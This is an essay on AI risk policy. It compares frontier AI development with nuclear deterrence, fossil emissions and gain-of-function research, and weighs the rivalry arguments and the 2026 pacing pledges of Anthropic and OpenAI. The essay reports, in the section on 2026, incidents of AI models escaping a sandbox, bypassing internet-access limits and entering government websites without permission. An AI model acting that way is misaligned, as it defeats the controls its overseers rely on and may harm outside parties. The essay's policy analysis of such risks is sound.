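Governments have dismantled tens of thousands of warheads, and a laboratory can incinerate a virus that has not escaped. When a country stops burning coal, the carbon dioxide it has already emitted stays in the air for centuries. An AI company can delete a model that exists only on its own computers, but it cannot recall one after it has published the weights (the numbers that training produces) or thieves have copied them. An AI system that had escaped human control and could resist being switched off would be as hard to undo as a pandemic or a nuclear war.

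Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, told New Humanist that the world had decades to deal with climate change but might not have as long for AI. However, the most dangerous AI systems do not exist yet, so governments could decide against building superintelligence without giving up anything that protects their citizens now. In this respect AI resembles mirror bacteria more than nuclear arsenals. Aaronson asked by what right anybody could take generative AI away from people who had already seen what it could do. His question is a reasonable objection to banning today's chatbots, but companies could keep selling those without training anything more dangerous.

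### Rivals who would go ahead anyway

The developers' other main argument is that if one of them stopped alone, it would achieve nothing or would help someone worse. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. According to Semafor, he was already arguing in January 2026 that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. The argument resembles the necessity defence of nuclear deterrence, which holds that a state must keep its weapons because giving them up alone would leave its enemies stronger.

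The parallel fails because building an AI system does not by itself deter anyone. A British warhead can protect Britain while it sits in a submarine, because an enemy fears what would follow an attack. A model on Anthropic's computers gives OpenAI or a Chinese company no such reason to stop training its own, and may give it a reason to hurry. Fear of retaliation also cannot prevent an accident that nobody chose. If two developers each had an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total would be

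1 − 0.98^2 ≈ 4%.

A second nuclear arsenal brings its own chance of accidents, but it may make the owner of the first less willing to attack.

AI could still help a state deter invasion, for example by improving its weapons or its defences against cyberattack. This is the strongest form of the race argument, but it supports a military programme better than a commercial race to sell AI assistants. Amodei also says that well-built AI would be one of the best defences against AI that others had built carelessly. That would protect against attacks rather than deter them, and it would help only if defenders could keep up with attackers, which nobody has shown they could.

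Häggström adds that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, as he writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Neither government has made agreement easy. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that the plan does include tighter controls on chip sales to China.

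Häggström argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that rivals' behaviour does not excuse a company that keeps developing AI, because anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), a proposal that Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have defended and Scott Alexander has argued against. His principle is compelling if stopping would delay the disaster, but a company could reply that its departure would put less careful people in the lead. Who is right depends on whether a famous company's public exit would alarm governments into restraining the others, and no frontier developer has tried it.

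### What developers did in 2026

Several companies did slow down, at least briefly. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, Altman talked to his staff about a voluntary pause that rivals would join, though *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) noted that agreement might be difficult.

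Amodei published his first pacing essay the day after Siddiqui's report. The essay links to a letter from AI company staff called *Pacing the Frontier* and says companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside companies, then coordinating the pace among democracies, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators. Altman promised the same, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

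OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again later that month. One of its agents had bypassed limits on its internet access, and others had entered government websites without permission. By 1 December it was unclear whether the pause was still in force, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

On 30 November both companies went further. Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, from November until at least January. It also promised not to use any new frontier model to improve later ones for the first 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. He wants a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days. OpenAI said it would rather never build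 superintelligence than give up human control of the future, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. It also proposed shared limits on AI's abilities, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that it did not say who would check them or what would happen to a company that broke them.

Outsiders have found these steps hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. The company had already disclosed a delay to investors in October, and released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Mowshowitz says that the evaluators have not received all the access the companies promised. But the delay did divert dozens of Anthropic's engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic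 Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), while some smaller-scale research continued.

Häggström calculates that Anthropic's voluntary 14-day rule would gain humanity 84 days (6 × 14) if we are six generations of models away from losing control and nothing else advances during the waits. He compares Anthropic to a motorist in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. On the same assumptions, Amodei's proposed law would gain 360 to 540 days. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. By his estimate, the law might gain enough time to matter, but the voluntary rule would not.

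### Citing precedent while asking for restraint

A company can consistently call for restraint in AI development while continuing to build AI, and the call does not make its conduct wrong. A motorist can vote for a higher petrol tax and keep driving until it passes, and Nye defends nuclear deterrence while urging states to rely on it less. An AI developer can likewise argue that everyone should slow down together and that slowing down alone would be useless.

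Amodei writes that building AI too fast is "reckless", and he thinks the industry must slow down, so he could at most cite deterrence or emissions to defend a slower and better-supervised project than the one now under way. He and Altman also cannot claim ignorance if the danger they have described comes about.

Amodei says that society must have a say in how people use AI, and OpenAI's essay says that society should decide how far AI may surpass people. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the argument from precedent, which implies that such a say is dispensable because nobody asked the world about nuclear weapons or coal. Amodei's statement, though, covers only how people use AI, not whether to build it. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be safe, which leaves that judgement to the company. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei explains neither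 why he thinks safe AI is possible nor how he would find out if he were wrong.

If the warnings are mostly marketing, as Kayser-Bril suspects, they are weak evidence of danger. But they would not help the companies' appeal to precedent, because people cannot knowingly accept a risk that its creators have misrepresented.

### Likenesses and differences

| | Nuclear deterrence | Fossil emissions | Gain-of-function research | Frontier AI development |
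|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the danger | The threat produces the benefit | By-product of useful energy | Possible accident or misuse | Possible loss of control or misuse |
| Who benefits | Nuclear states and allies; perhaps others, through peace | Most people now, the rich most; future people bear much of the cost | Possibly everyone, through better defences against disease | Companies and users now; possibly everyone later |
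| Evidence of danger | Proven weapons; uncertain chance of war | Measured harm; uncertain extremes | Recorded infections; disputed chance of a pandemic | Recorded incidents; disputed chance of catastrophe |
| Reversibility | States can dismantle weapons but not undo a war | Warming lasts for centuries | Laboratories can destroy samples but not recall an escaped virus | Companies can delete private models but not recall published ones; loss of control might be permanent |
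| Effect of stopping alone | Might invite attack | Small but real reduction in harm | Removes that laboratory's risk, unless another takes over the work | Depends on whether rivals slow down or take over |
| Who controls it | Nine states | Billions of users; a few dozen large producers | A small number of laboratories and funders | Roughly five to fifteen companies |
| Main likeness to AI | Few decision-makers, who fear their rivals | Private companies selling something useful | One failure could spread worldwide | |
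| Main difference from AI | Possessing the weapon can deter an enemy | Harm builds up gradually and people can measure it | Public funders can halt much of the work | |
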